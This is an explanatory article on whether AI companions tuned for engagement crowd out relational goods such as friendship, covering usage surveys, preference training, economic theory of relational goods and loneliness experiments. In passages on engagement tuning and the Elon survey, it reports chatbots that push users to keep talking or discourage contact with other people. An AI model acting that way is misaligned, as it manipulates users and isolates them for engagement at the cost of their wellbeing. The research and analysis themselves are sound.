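# Can AI companions tuned for engagement crowd out goods that exist only between people?

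## What are AI companions, and who uses them?

An AI companion is an AI system that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its developer intended that use. Nearly all AI companions today are chatbots that run on large language models. Psychologists, economists and regulators have taken an interest in them because time spent with a chatbot may replace time with other people. People could then lose what economists call relational goods, such as friendship, which exist only when particular people produce and enjoy them together.

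### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

Replika, Character.AI and Nomi are the best-known apps built to be companions. Autonomy's *Me, Myself and AI* (2025), a report on young people in the UK, describes such products as artificial personas that simulate an ongoing relationship, often with a human-like avatar, a personality the user can adjust and a long-term memory. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose assistants, and their makers say that companion-like use is rare, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*. Users move freely between the two kinds of product. Sara Megan Kay, whom Axios interviewed, discovered Replika in 2021 and came to regard her Replika chatbot, Jack, as her husband. She now also talks with Jack through other AI tools.

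Far more people use general-purpose assistants for companionship than use apps designed for it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 UK adults how often they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. A third (33%) had done so in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a UK government summary of the same survey, reports that 68% of those who had used AI this way used general-purpose assistants and 5% used apps designed for companionship. Respondents could name several products. These figures equal about 22% and under 2% of all the adults surveyed.

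Dedicated companion apps are still a large business. The English-language ones have over 16 million daily and 68 million monthly users worldwide, by Autonomy's count. Someone who installs an app for a relationship probably uses it more intensely than someone who vents to ChatGPT after a bad day, so findings about one group may not apply to the other.

### How many people, and what the surveys count

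Gallup published the newest large survey, run with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, on 17 November 2026. It covered 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August (Antipov 2026, *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have a close human friend. Companion users reported more loneliness than others, but the survey could not establish why.

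Opinions of these companions varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries, the most common rating was a middling one.

Other surveys have produced figures from a quarter to four-fifths, and much of the spread comes from differences in their questions. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, reported on people who use a language model at least weekly. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counted anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement, as a companion user. Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher, asked about any experience at all in a US-UK survey covered by Axios.

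| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults, 2025 | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Enock and Margetts | UK adults who use language models at least weekly, December 2025 | Personal and emotional support, including help with decisions | 31% |
| Enock and Margetts | The same | Meaningful conversation, at least occasionally | 25% |
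| Elon University | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Any of seven personal uses in the past six months, including entertainment | 27% |
| Gallup, in Gault | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, mid-2026 | Use as a companion, separate from advice | 33% |
| Pasquarelli, in Axios | People aged 18 to 34 in the US and UK | Some experience with chatbots for companionship | Nearly 80% |
| Autonomy | People aged 18 to 24 in the UK | Ever having interacted with an AI companion | 80% |

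The two 33% figures match by coincidence. Kirk and colleagues asked about emotional support and companionship in one question, while Gallup reported advice separately; including advice would have raised Gallup's figure to at least 68%. Of the people in Elon's 27%, two-thirds had used AI to entertain themselves, but only 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Those last two groups make up roughly 5% and 2% of US adult internet users. Pasquarelli similarly reports that nearly 80% of young adults had some experience of AI companionship, but fewer than 10% of people aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group reported a higher rate.

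AI companionship looks less common in message logs than in the surveys. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%. *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, a post by one of the researchers behind those figures, uses them to reject a widely read claim, based on posts in online forums, that therapy and companionship are the top use of generative AI. The correction is fair, but the share of messages is a poor guide to the number of people who use chatbots this way. If a third of users occasionally confide in a chatbot but mostly ask it about recipes and spreadsheets, confiding will make up a small share of messages. Even 1.9% of 2.5 billion is about 48 million messages a day.

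Companion use is most common among young people and people who use AI heavily for other purposes. Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users in the UK sample were 11 times as likely as others to have sought company or support from it. In the US, Elon's survey found that 36% to 38% of internet users under 50 used AI companions, compared with 17% or less of older users. Surveys disagree about whether use is more common among men or women. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), which announced Enock and Margetts's results, reports that women are more likely than men to use AI for emotional support. Elon found higher companion use among men (30%) than women (24%), perhaps because its definition includes entertainment.

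### Ratings and engagement

A chatbot gets its manner largely from ratings. Its developer first trains a language model to predict the next word on a huge amount of text, which makes the model fluent but not especially helpful or polite. The next step is preference training. In the classic version, people pick the better of two replies to the same message, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving every reply a score. The usual formula sets the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B at 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is about 73%. The developer then has the chatbot write many replies and gradually adjusts it so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

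From this, the chatbot learns which replies people approve of at the moment of reading. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically collect these judgements in single, short interactions, even though people go on to use the product for months.

Companies measure engagement by recording what users do, including how many open the product, how long they stay, how many messages they send and how many come back. These measures can rank the same sites differently. According to *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), romantic and sexual sites draw 44% of UK visits to companion websites, but their users spend less time per session and return less often than users of sites that mix romance with coaching and personal support. Another common measure divides daily users by monthly users. Autonomy's totals for companion apps give 16/68, or about 24%, meaning that roughly one in four of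 the month's users opened an app on an average day.

High ratings don't always mean high engagement. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to word an apology to her sister, likes the answer, closes the app and rings her sister. She would rate the exchange highly but would have used the app for only two minutes. Her neighbour might chat for two hours every night and rate most of the replies as middling. Early ratings can also be a poor guide to later ones. In trials with the UK sample, Kirk and colleagues found that first impressions overstated how engaging people would find a warm, bond-inviting model after a month.

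The phrase "tuned for engagement" tends to blur several different practices. A company could train a model directly on session length or return visits. It could give two versions of a model to different users and keep whichever brings more people back. It could leave the model alone and add notifications. Or it could train only on ratings and find that people stay longer. The engagement is unintended only in the last case, and users can't tell from the finished product which case applies.

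### Measuring loneliness, isolation and the size of an effect

Loneliness is the feeling of lacking connection, and isolation is having little actual contact with people. A widower who sees nobody for days may feel content, while a student in a crowded dormitory may feel very lonely. An AI companion could ease its user's loneliness while the user sees less of other people. In a study that measured only loneliness, this would look like a success.

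Researchers measure loneliness with questionnaires such as the UCLA-8, a short form of a scale from the University of California, Los Angeles. People rate how often each of eight statements, such as "I lack companionship" and "I feel left out", applies to them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often), for a total between 8 and 32. Researchers often measure isolation with the six-question Lubben scale. People report how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, could call on for help, and feel able to talk to about private matters, then answer the same questions about friends. Totals run from 0 to 30, and low scores indicate isolation.

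The Lubben scale counts the people in someone's social network but doesn't measure the time spent with them. A man who used to have dinner with four friends every Friday and now only messages each of them once a month could keep the same score. The scale could therefore miss a lot of displacement, meaning less time or fewer meetings with other people because of AI use. Time diaries or records of calls and meetings would show it sooner.

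Because scales differ in length, researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose a group's UCLA-8 scores average 18, with an SD of 5. If a month with a chatbot lowers the average to 17.5, the effect is half a point divided by 5, or 0.1 SD. The average would fall by that much if half the group moved one answer down by one step. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 0.1 SD drop would leave a person who began in the middle of the group less lonely than about 54% of its original members. By a rough convention in psychology, 0.2 SD is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

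An average can also hide a serious effect on a few people. If one user in 50 became lonelier by 5 points and the other 49 did not change, the group's average loneliness would rise by 0.02 SD, which is too small for most trials to detect.

### Three links in one chain

The claim that engagement-tuned companions crowd out human relationships is a chain of three claims:

1. Tuning for satisfaction or engagement changes how the assistant behaves.
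2. The assistant's behaviour changes how people spend their time, so that they have less contact with one another.
3. The lost contact costs them relational goods, and nothing of equal worth takes their place.

AI use could reduce human contact even without engagement tuning. Two-thirds of the young people Gallup surveyed ask AI for advice. A teenager who once took such questions to an older cousin may now take them to ChatGPT simply because the answers are quick and good.

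Tuning could also work as a company hopes without affecting friendships. Gault reports that six in ten of the same respondents often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, so extra time with a chatbot might replace time on TikTok. In Elon University's survey, 27% of companion users said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, and 6% said that it at times discourages them from talking with other people. Asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family, 11% chose AI and 27% valued both about equally. These answers record impressions and preferences rather than how people spend their time, so they do not settle whether chatbot use reduces time with friends.

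Some lost hours of company also matter more than others. Someone who skips a dull work gathering to chat with Replika may lose very little, but someone who stops calling an old friend loses much more, and so does the friend, even though the friend never used the app.

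## Which goods exist only between people?

Until the late 1980s, standard economics had no category for goods that two friends can only have or lose together. Then four scholars, each working on a different problem, began to write about these "relational goods" at almost the same time. In *Relational Goods*, Bruni credits the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1986), the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati (1986), the economist Benedetto Gui (1987) and the political scientist Carole Uhlaner (1989).

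Nussbaum's book *The Fragility of Goodness* is about how far a good life depends on luck. Following Aristotle, she argued that friendship and political membership are part of a good life but also expose it to loss, because friends die and cities turn against their residents. Aristotle had to leave Athens twice under political pressure, according to *Friendship and Tragedy*, a First Things essay on her book. For Nussbaum, the relationship itself is the good, so the good begins and ends when the relationship does.

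*Relational Goods and Their Subjects* (Donati, 2014) defines a relational good as a shared good that depends on how people act toward one another, and that they can enjoy only while they keep acting that way. Donati wanted a name for goods that belong neither to the state nor to the market. His example is a nursery that parents start in rooms their town provides. The parents run it, so it looks private, but they also admit other children and answer to the town's inspectors.

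Gui (2005), in *From Transactions to Encounters*, treats any face-to-face interaction as an "encounter", a production process with more than one output. A doctor and a patient, for example, produce a diagnosis and also some pleasure or displeasure in each other's company.

Uhlaner wanted to explain why people vote. Voting takes time and a single vote almost never decides an election, so a citizen who weighs only that time against the chance of changing the result should stay at home. Uhlaner argued that part of the reward comes from other people, such as a spouse who cares whether you vote. In her 1989 definition, people can possess relational goods only "by mutual agreement that they exist", after a person and "non-arbitrary others" have acted together. "Non-arbitrary" means that it matters who the others are.

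### Private, public, club and relational goods

Economists usually sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether anyone can keep other people out. A sandwich is a private good on both counts. Clean air is a public good, because my breathing leaves plenty for you and nobody can shut you out. A members' swimming pool is a club good, because the club can turn outsiders away and members can share the water until it gets crowded.

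Bruni points out that neither test captures whether people have anything to do with each other. Two strangers who admire the same painting in a museum consume it separately, even if they stand side by side. Uhlaner (2015), in *Relational Goods and Overcoming Barriers to Collective Action*, therefore asks whether a good requires other people and whether it matters who they are.

| Type of good | Example | Can one person enjoy it alone? | Does it matter who shares it? |
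|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A banana | Yes | No |
| Public | Clean air | Yes | No |
| Club | A members' pool | Yes | No, as long as they belong |
| Relational | Friendship | No | Yes |

Her best-known example is a sunset, a public good that a woman can enjoy alone. She enjoys it more with a friend, and the additional enjoyment is a relational good. If she would rate the evening 6 out of 10 alone and 9 with her friend, the relational good is worth 3 points to her. She loses those 3 points if the friend stays at home, even though the sunset is the same.

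Uhlaner at first classed relational goods as a kind of local public good, because they benefit two or more people at once. Becchetti, Giachin Ricca and Pelloni (2009), in *On the Causal Impact of Relational Goods on Happiness*, prefer the term "anti-rival". My neighbour's breathing does me no harm, but I benefit from a friendship only because my friend takes part in it. Bruni considers the public-good label misleading and, like Uhlaner's later papers, treats relational goods as a third type, alongside private and public goods.

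### Six characteristics

Luigino Bruni and Stefano Zamagni combined the early definitions of relational goods into a list of six characteristics in 2007. Uhlaner checks her own view against that list in *Relational Goods and Resolving the Paradox of Political Participation* (2014).

*Identity* means that the good depends on who the other person is. If someone's closest friend moves abroad, another person can't take that friend's place. The value of money, like that of a friendship, rests on mutual agreement, but a banknote is worth the same whoever hands it over.

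*Reciprocity* means that each person takes part and responds to the other. Two sisters who confide in each other have it, but a man secretly in love with a colleague does not, however strong his feelings. Bruni quotes Nussbaum as saying that Aristotle would not call anything love or friendship once the shared activity and communication had stopped.

*Simultaneity* means that people produce the good by enjoying it. A baker can make a loaf hours before anyone eats it, but friends on a trip create the relational good while they travel together. One friend may have done all the booking, but another who comes along and ignores everyone gets only a tourist trip, in Bruni's example, so nobody can enjoy the relational good as a pure free rider. Simultaneity alone doesn't make a good relational, since a barber also produces a haircut while the customer receives it.

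A dinner between friends differs in motivation from a dinner between two people who want to close a deal, even if the restaurant, the food and the conversation are identical. Bruni says the dinner yields no relational good if the diners value each other's company only as a means to the contract.

*Emergence* means that something arises between people, often unplanned, that exceeds what each of them brought. Bruni imagines a business meeting that produces only the decisions on its agenda until someone takes a call from home. The meeting stops, that person starts to talk about the children, and for a few minutes the participants can enjoy one another's company.

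The last characteristic is being a *good in itself* and not merchandise. An evening with a friend meets a need but, unlike a concert ticket, has no market price. It still has an opportunity cost, which is whatever else the two friends could have done with the time. Bruni warns against using that cost to measure the evening's value. That logic would make an executive's hour of prayer worth a thousand times a housewife's.

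Uhlaner treats motivation, emergence and being a good in itself as a single requirement that people value the relationship for its own sake. Donati also requires a shared history, which is not on the list. He considers a moment of kindness between a customer and a shopkeeper too brief to count.

A relationship can also have several of these characteristics and still do harm. Donati describes "relational evils", such as an association whose members trust one another less the more they take part. Old enemies may know each other thoroughly and watch each other closely. Hooker (2021), in *Does Having Deep Personal Relationships Constitute an Element of Well-Being?*, thinks it very implausible that such enmity is in itself part of anyone's well-being, even if it sometimes has useful effects.

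### Direct and indirect, consumption and instrumental

Friendship is the standard example of a relational good, but Uhlaner needed a concept that could also explain mass politics. She calls a relational good direct when the people involved know each other personally, usually from meeting face to face, though she allows that the contact may be virtual. A good is indirect when people value belonging to a group whose members they mostly haven't met, such as those who share their ancestral homeland. Some cases fall in between, such as a campaign office, where volunteers know some of their fellow supporters and only imagine the rest.

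Uhlaner also separates consumption goods, which come from the relationship or the shared action itself, from instrumental goods, which depend on what the action achieves.

| | Consumption | Instrumental |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two friends watch a sunset | Neighbours on a few city blocks campaign together and win recognition from city hall |
| Indirect | A protester against whaling feels more fully an environmentalist | A donor to the National Organization for Women shares in the recognition that feminists gain |

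The instrumental type is harder to grasp. Suppose the whaling protest leads to tighter regulation. Every environmentalist benefits from the regulation, including those who stayed at home, so it is an ordinary public good. The group also gains standing, but Uhlaner argues that only people who took part can claim a share of that. One action can yield both types. People who joined the 1969 Stonewall riots in New York grew closer to one another and shared in the gay rights movement's new visibility.

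How people do something together affects how much of the good they get. Uhlaner compares two friends who telephone voters for a candidate. They share a cause even if each calls from her own home, but if they sit in the same room they also have each other's company, which a record of hours spent campaigning would not show.

The evidence for indirect relational goods is less developed than the theory. Uhlaner cites Le's study of a politically active ethnic enclave. Residents participated more if they felt part of the group, cared about being seen as members and believed members were expected to take part. The link was strongest for activities that others could see. This fits Uhlaner's account, but fear of disapproval would produce much the same pattern, and she accepts that other explanations are possible.

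Gui's main distinction is between what people enjoy during an encounter and what they carry into the next one. He calls the second "relational capital", meaning things, such as familiarity, that belong to one relationship and grow or decline from one meeting to the next. Donati and Calvo (2014), in *New Insights into Relational Goods*, similarly list growing with use and weakening with disuse among the basic characteristics of relational goods. Two friends who cancel dinner therefore lose the evening and perhaps a little of what would have made the next one enjoyable.

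### Is the good the relationship or something it yields?

Nussbaum and Donati hold that the relationship itself is the relational good. Gui instead sees a friendship as a series of encounters that produce relational goods, among other things. Bruni attributes Gui's view to Uhlaner, but Uhlaner rejects that reading and calls friendship itself a relational good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Relationship Goods* (2018) suggests that the distinction may be purely analytical, since words such as "love" refer both to a relationship and to what people get from it.

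Something that produces the same pleasant feeling as a relationship can substitute for it only if the good is the feeling and not the relationship itself. For this reason, Donati criticises economists who treat relational goods as interchangeable with material ones. In his view, a relational good is the relation on which people's well-being depends, and nothing else can take its place.

Nussbaum's argument, as First Things reconstructs it, is that friendship is part of a good life and not only a means to one. Friends give advice, but so do other people. Friends also help us know ourselves, perhaps better than anything else can, but this still makes them a means to something further. The argument therefore relies on Aristotle's observation that nobody would choose to have all the good things in the world alone. If a life with every other good still seems badly incomplete without friends, friendship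 must be more than a way to get those other goods.

Hooker discusses an imaginary man who has every experience of friendship but whose friends are an illusion. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters must say that this man lacks nothing. Hooker then compares two lives with equal pleasure, knowledge, achievement and autonomy, only one of which contains deep personal relationships. The life with those relationships seems better to him, provided that the other people have qualities that merit affection. A determined hedonist can reject these appeals to intuition, but they do show that the disagreement is about what makes a life go well, so a survey of how people feel could not settle it.

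### How pure must the motives be?

Becchetti and colleagues take the strictest position, holding that relational goods can't come from paid work because the people involved must not be using the relationship as a means to something else. Bruni is more permissive and allows a relational good to arise within a business relationship if it isn't wholly or mainly due to the business. Uhlaner allows useful side effects. If a friend later helps you get a job interview, the friendship is still a relational good, as long as you didn't pursue it for that purpose.

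Uhlaner's version fits ordinary life best, since most friends are useful to each other at some point. The strict rule is also very hard to apply in research. Becchetti and colleagues themselves measured relational goods with an index of how often Germans attended social gatherings, cultural events and church, played sport or volunteered, from 0 (never) to 3 (every week). The index can't distinguish someone who goes to church for the company from someone who goes to find clients, and it would even count a man who goes to the opera alone. Most time-use studies have the same limitation because they count occasions when relational goods could arise.

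### How anonymous can the other person be?

All these writers exclude complete anonymity, but they disagree about what else is needed. Uhlaner thinks that "a very short step away from anonymity" may be enough, and that an outside observer can't tell when people have taken it, because it depends on how each person experiences the contact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is stricter about personal relationship goods, which it says require direct, personal interaction. Strangers can have this if the contact is substantial enough, but a one-off exchange with a clerk often lacks it. Donati accepts relational goods among members of an association who have never met, but he requires a shared history, which rules out most chance encounters.

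Gui finds relational goods in more chance encounters than Donati does, even those between two customers of the same shop. Replacing a shop's cashiers with machines would therefore destroy some relational goods on Gui's view but very few on Donati's.

### Five hard cases

A woman who has seen the same paid therapist every Thursday for three years would not accept a stand-in, and the two respond closely to each other. But he knows all about her divorce while she knows almost nothing about his life, and the sessions would end if she stopped paying. Becchetti and colleagues' rule excludes this relationship entirely. Gui's approach treats the therapy as a service and any warmth between the two as a relational good produced alongside it. That seems right, because the fee secures the therapist's time and skill but can't guarantee that he likes her. Even so, the relationship falls short of what Hooker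 calls a deep one, in which each person understands the other's character and has strong affection for them.

When one pen friend writes on Monday and the other reads the letter on Friday, they never produce and enjoy anything at the same moment, so Bruni's wording seems to exclude them. Uhlaner's reading of simultaneity is more helpful. It requires that the good be present for both people and that each value the fact that the other shares it. Pen friends can meet that condition. Hooker goes further and imagines two women who have never interacted but have read many books and reports about each other. He thinks they could know each other well enough for a deep relationship, though he recognises that others will disagree. Pen friends have a stronger claim, since they answer each other. If one pen friend died and her brother secretly kept up the letters in her style, the survivor might notice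 no change, but the friendship would be over.

Uhlaner says she may get a relational good from watching a play with strangers, because she recognises them as somehow like her. Donati would find no shared history here. We can test her claim by imagining the same performance in an empty theatre with recorded laughter. If the recording would restore all the lost enjoyment, the audience supplied only atmosphere. Anything still missing would be a relational good, though a slight one.

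A dog's owner would not swap him for another dog, and he greets her in a way that he greets nobody else. It matters to the relationship who each of them is, and there is some reciprocity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* (2005) also requires that each friend care about the other's welfare for the other's sake, which is hard to establish for a dog. Uhlaner's definition requires mutual agreement between persons, so its wording excludes animals. The bond with a pet is best seen as a partial case, since the animal has a life that goes better or worse because of the owner.

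A fan may know a singer's history, opinions and moods better than her own cousin's, but the singer doesn't know the fan exists. Hooker's two readers at least studied each other, whereas the singer doesn't return the fan's knowledge or affection, so the bond lacks reciprocity however much it means to her. Fans do recognise one another as members of the same group, which is an indirect relational good, and it becomes a direct one if two of them become friends.

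### A checklist

The questions below can be asked about a person, an animal or a chatbot. Uhlaner treats identity, reciprocity and simultaneity as the core, so a candidate is ruled out if the answer to any of the first three questions is "no". It is a weak or disputed case if only a later answer is "no".

1. Would something be lost if another party took this one's place and behaved in the same way?
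2. Does each party take part and respond to the other as someone in particular?
3. Is the good there for both parties, so that it ends for both if either withdraws?
4. Would they still want each other's company if the money or other outside benefit stopped?
5. Does something arise between them that neither could have supplied alone?
6. Do they value the relationship for itself, as well as for the feelings or favours it brings?

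## Can an AI companion supply such a good itself?

Today's AI companions probably can't supply a relational good. If they could, people could see less of one another and lose nothing by it. Companions ease loneliness for a while, and many users grow very fond of them, but a relational good has to exist for both parties, and nobody has good evidence that it exists for the companion. This could change if AI systems turn out to have interests, meaning things can go well or badly for them.

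### The checklist applied to a companion

| Characteristic | The user's side | The companion's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Treats this companion as irreplaceable | Its maker can swap the model and keep the name and memories | Disputed |
| Reciprocity | Confides and offers comfort | Gives fitting, personal replies, with no known concern behind them | Disputed |
| Simultaneity | Enjoys the conversation | Enjoys nothing, unless it has interests | Fails, unless it has interests |
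| Motivation | Often comes only for the company | Cannot choose to stay or leave | Fails |
| Emergence | Helps to build a shared history | Adds replies that nobody scripted | Mostly met |
| Good in itself | May value the bond for its own sake | Values nothing, unless it has interests | Met on one side only |

Users treat their companions as particular individuals. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed sexual role-play from the app. Afterwards, users who had known their companion for months or years called it cold, distant and "a different person". Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, takes such cases as evidence that the companion has no stable identity. When a doctor retires, her patients start a new relationship with her successor, but when a company replaces the model behind a companion, the old relationship formally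 continues with a new model that has the chat history.

The identity test is whether a good depends on who supplies it, and a good that survives any replacement with the same behaviour fails that test. This holds even if, as a defender could say, a companion is just its manner and memories, so that a new model reproducing both would be the same companion.

Bruni calls reciprocity fundamental to every existing definition of a relational good. A companion responds to its user individually. For example, it may ask on Thursday about the interview she mentioned on Monday. But friendship also requires people to care about each other for the other's sake, and *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that helpful acts alone don't amount to this care, since a paid worker can perform them too.

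Companions do best on emergence. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) reviews studies finding that users shape a companion's personality over time and experience the result as a history the two produced together. Lange doubts that anything truly shared can form if an outside designer fully determines one party's contributions. But Lange accepts that the company sets only the range of possible replies, not each reply, which leaves room for things that neither the company nor the user planned.

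Whether AI systems have interests matters most for simultaneity and for valuing the bond in itself. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) state in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that these systems can't feel emotion or concern, while Lange takes no position on what an AI system is. If a companion did have interests, the friendship could be good for both parties, and it would be more like the one between a dog and its owner. But the companion still couldn't leave, and its maker could still rewrite its affections overnight. So a companion would need interests to supply a full relational good, but having them wouldn't be enough.

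### The case that it cannot

In *Social Snacks*, Meryl Ye (2026), a researcher at the institute Data & Society, draws on interviews with people who use chatbots for emotional support. They like that a chatbot doesn't judge them, is always available and can't be burdened. Ye argues that each advantage removes part of what makes a relationship worth having. A companion can't be burdened because it has no needs and nothing its user does affects it. A man who forgets a friend's birthday hurts her and has to make up for it, but he has nothing to repair if he ignores his companion for a month.

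The companion also has no choice about being there. A friend who visits on a Friday night could have gone somewhere else, and her host enjoys the visit partly because she chose to come.

Lange builds a related argument on control. The norms of personal relationships, such as commitment and making up after a quarrel, presuppose three conditions:

1. What each party contributes comes from within the relationship and not from an outsider's specifications.
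2. No outsider can change at will how either party behaves in it.
3. No outsider can replace either party while the relationship formally continues.

A companion run by a company fails all three. Lange compares the arrangement to Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano supplies the words that Christian uses to woo Roxane. Even if Roxane knew this, she couldn't hold Christian to words that were never his, and she isn't talking to Cyrano. Similarly, a Replika user who feels betrayed by an update can reproach the companion, but it didn't make the change, and the company that did isn't part of the conversation.

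The control argument applies to fewer cases than the argument from stakes, because someone who runs an open model on his own computer isn't affected by the company's later changes. He can rewrite the companion himself, but having that control hardly makes it a friend.

The best reply to this case is that many good human relationships are lopsided. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) points out that only some traditions make friendship depend on equal reciprocity. For Epicureans, a friend is someone whose presence reduces fear and makes life better, and Confucian ethics highly values unequal bonds such as that of parent and child. Newborns also don't choose their parents and can't leave them. Among philosophers of technology, John Danaher has defended friendship with robots, and Sven Nyholm considers human-robot relationships genuine but asymmetric, in Lange's summary. One can also argue that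 we judge human friends by their behaviour, since we can't observe their minds directly either.

These examples do weaken the demand for equality and free choice, but they don't remove the need for stakes, because the newborn has a life that the relationship can make better or worse. When we judge friends by what they do, we also pay special attention to what they give up to do it. An AI companion gives up nothing by sending a kind message at 3 a.m., unlike a friend who loses a night's sleep to sit in a hospital corridor.

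### The case that it can in part

Users of companion apps report strong bonds with their companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews surveys in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. They expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology, though less than that of a pet. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship, so the case that an AI can supply such a good itself is much stronger for dedicated companions than for general-purpose assistants.

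Some users also value what they do for the companion. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), one Replika user said that time spent caring for the chatbot had probably prevented suicide twice.

Most of these people don't seem to be confused, either. In *All the Lonely People*, Garofalo and Vecchione (2025) report that the chatbot users they interviewed often began by saying they knew it wasn't real. The users still described the relief and comfort as genuine. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found the same combination in online discussions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which is about teenagers, concludes that companion AI is more than a stand-in for a friend, therapist or partner. On that view, a bond with a companion could be a good of its own kind, even if it isn't friendship.

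The reply is that all of this describes only one side of the relationship. A fan's devotion to a singer is also real, but it doesn't make them friends. People also seem to care who is on the other side. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) compared human partners with AI-generated ones. In the first study, which PsyPost describes, 322 people exchanged increasingly personal questions and answers by text. Everyone expected a human partner, but half got a fictional character written by a Google language model. In emotional conversations, the AI-written partner produced more closeness than real people did, but only when participants thought it was human, which suggests that people want more than the right words.

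Garofalo and Vecchione interviewed people who would rather confide in a friend or a professional but felt they could reach neither. If someone in that position talks to a chatbot, she gains some comfort without giving up human company, so the companion has crowded nothing out, even if it supplies no relational good.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

De Freitas and colleagues ran the most direct short comparison of chatbots and people in April 2023. They assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes talking to another worker, talking to a chatbot, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to a chatbot that posed as a person, and the researchers kept only the 37% who believed it. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

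| 15 minutes spent | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points, or roughly 0.25 SD, in both the human and the chatbot group. The fall in the YouTube group was too small to rule out chance. With only about 50 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between talking to a person and talking to a chatbot. The researchers also excluded about half of the 601 people they had recruited, mostly over one confusing question, but the results held when those people were included.

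A larger experiment with 1,381 people tested which features of a chatbot reduce loneliness. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4 but had different instructions. A warm companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant by 2.1, while a bot that could only do tasks such as arithmetic and grammar made no difference. On a 100-point measure of feeling heard, the companion scored 71, the assistant 25 and the limited bot 12. In a statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for more of the companion's advantage than its conversational skill did.

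Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, disagrees about what such a score means. He told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person, because "there's nothing there". Both views could be right, because the questionnaire asked whether the chatbot seemed to put itself in the user's shoes, and a user can agree that it seemed to while knowing that nobody was there to do so.

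De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long study in which 314 people chatted for 15 minutes a day and 362 only reported how lonely they felt. Each chat lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average, but the relief did not build up over the week. Loneliness declined slightly in both groups, so the decline can't be attributed to the chatbot. Ratings after a chat were about 5 points below those of the comparison group, so before each day's chat, users were about as lonely as people with no chatbot.

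### Two weeks with a chatbot

A team led by Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, published a longer comparison in 2026. They recruited 296 students in their first term at university, when old friends are far away and new ones are still scarce. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the team randomly assigned each student to one of three daily tasks for two weeks:

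- texting another first-year student, chosen at random
- chatting with "Sam", a bot designed to act as an ideal supportive friend
- writing a one-sentence journal entry.

Students in the two chat groups sent eight to ten messages a day on average. Everyone filled in the UCLA loneliness scale before the study and again on day 15.

Loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted a peer and by about 2% among those who talked to Sam or wrote in a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam did improve students' mood, and they felt less negative after chatting with it than after journaling. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the peer group swapped contact details at the end. In the week after the study, students with a human partner were more than twice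 as likely to keep chatting as those with the bot, Metko writes in the newsletter BrainPost.

The comparison was not perfectly even. The paired students met briefly in person before they started texting. De Freitas criticises this and adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Few of the students were very lonely to begin with. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, the thesis on which the paper is based, Li (2025) calls the result "initial evidence" that a peer may work better.

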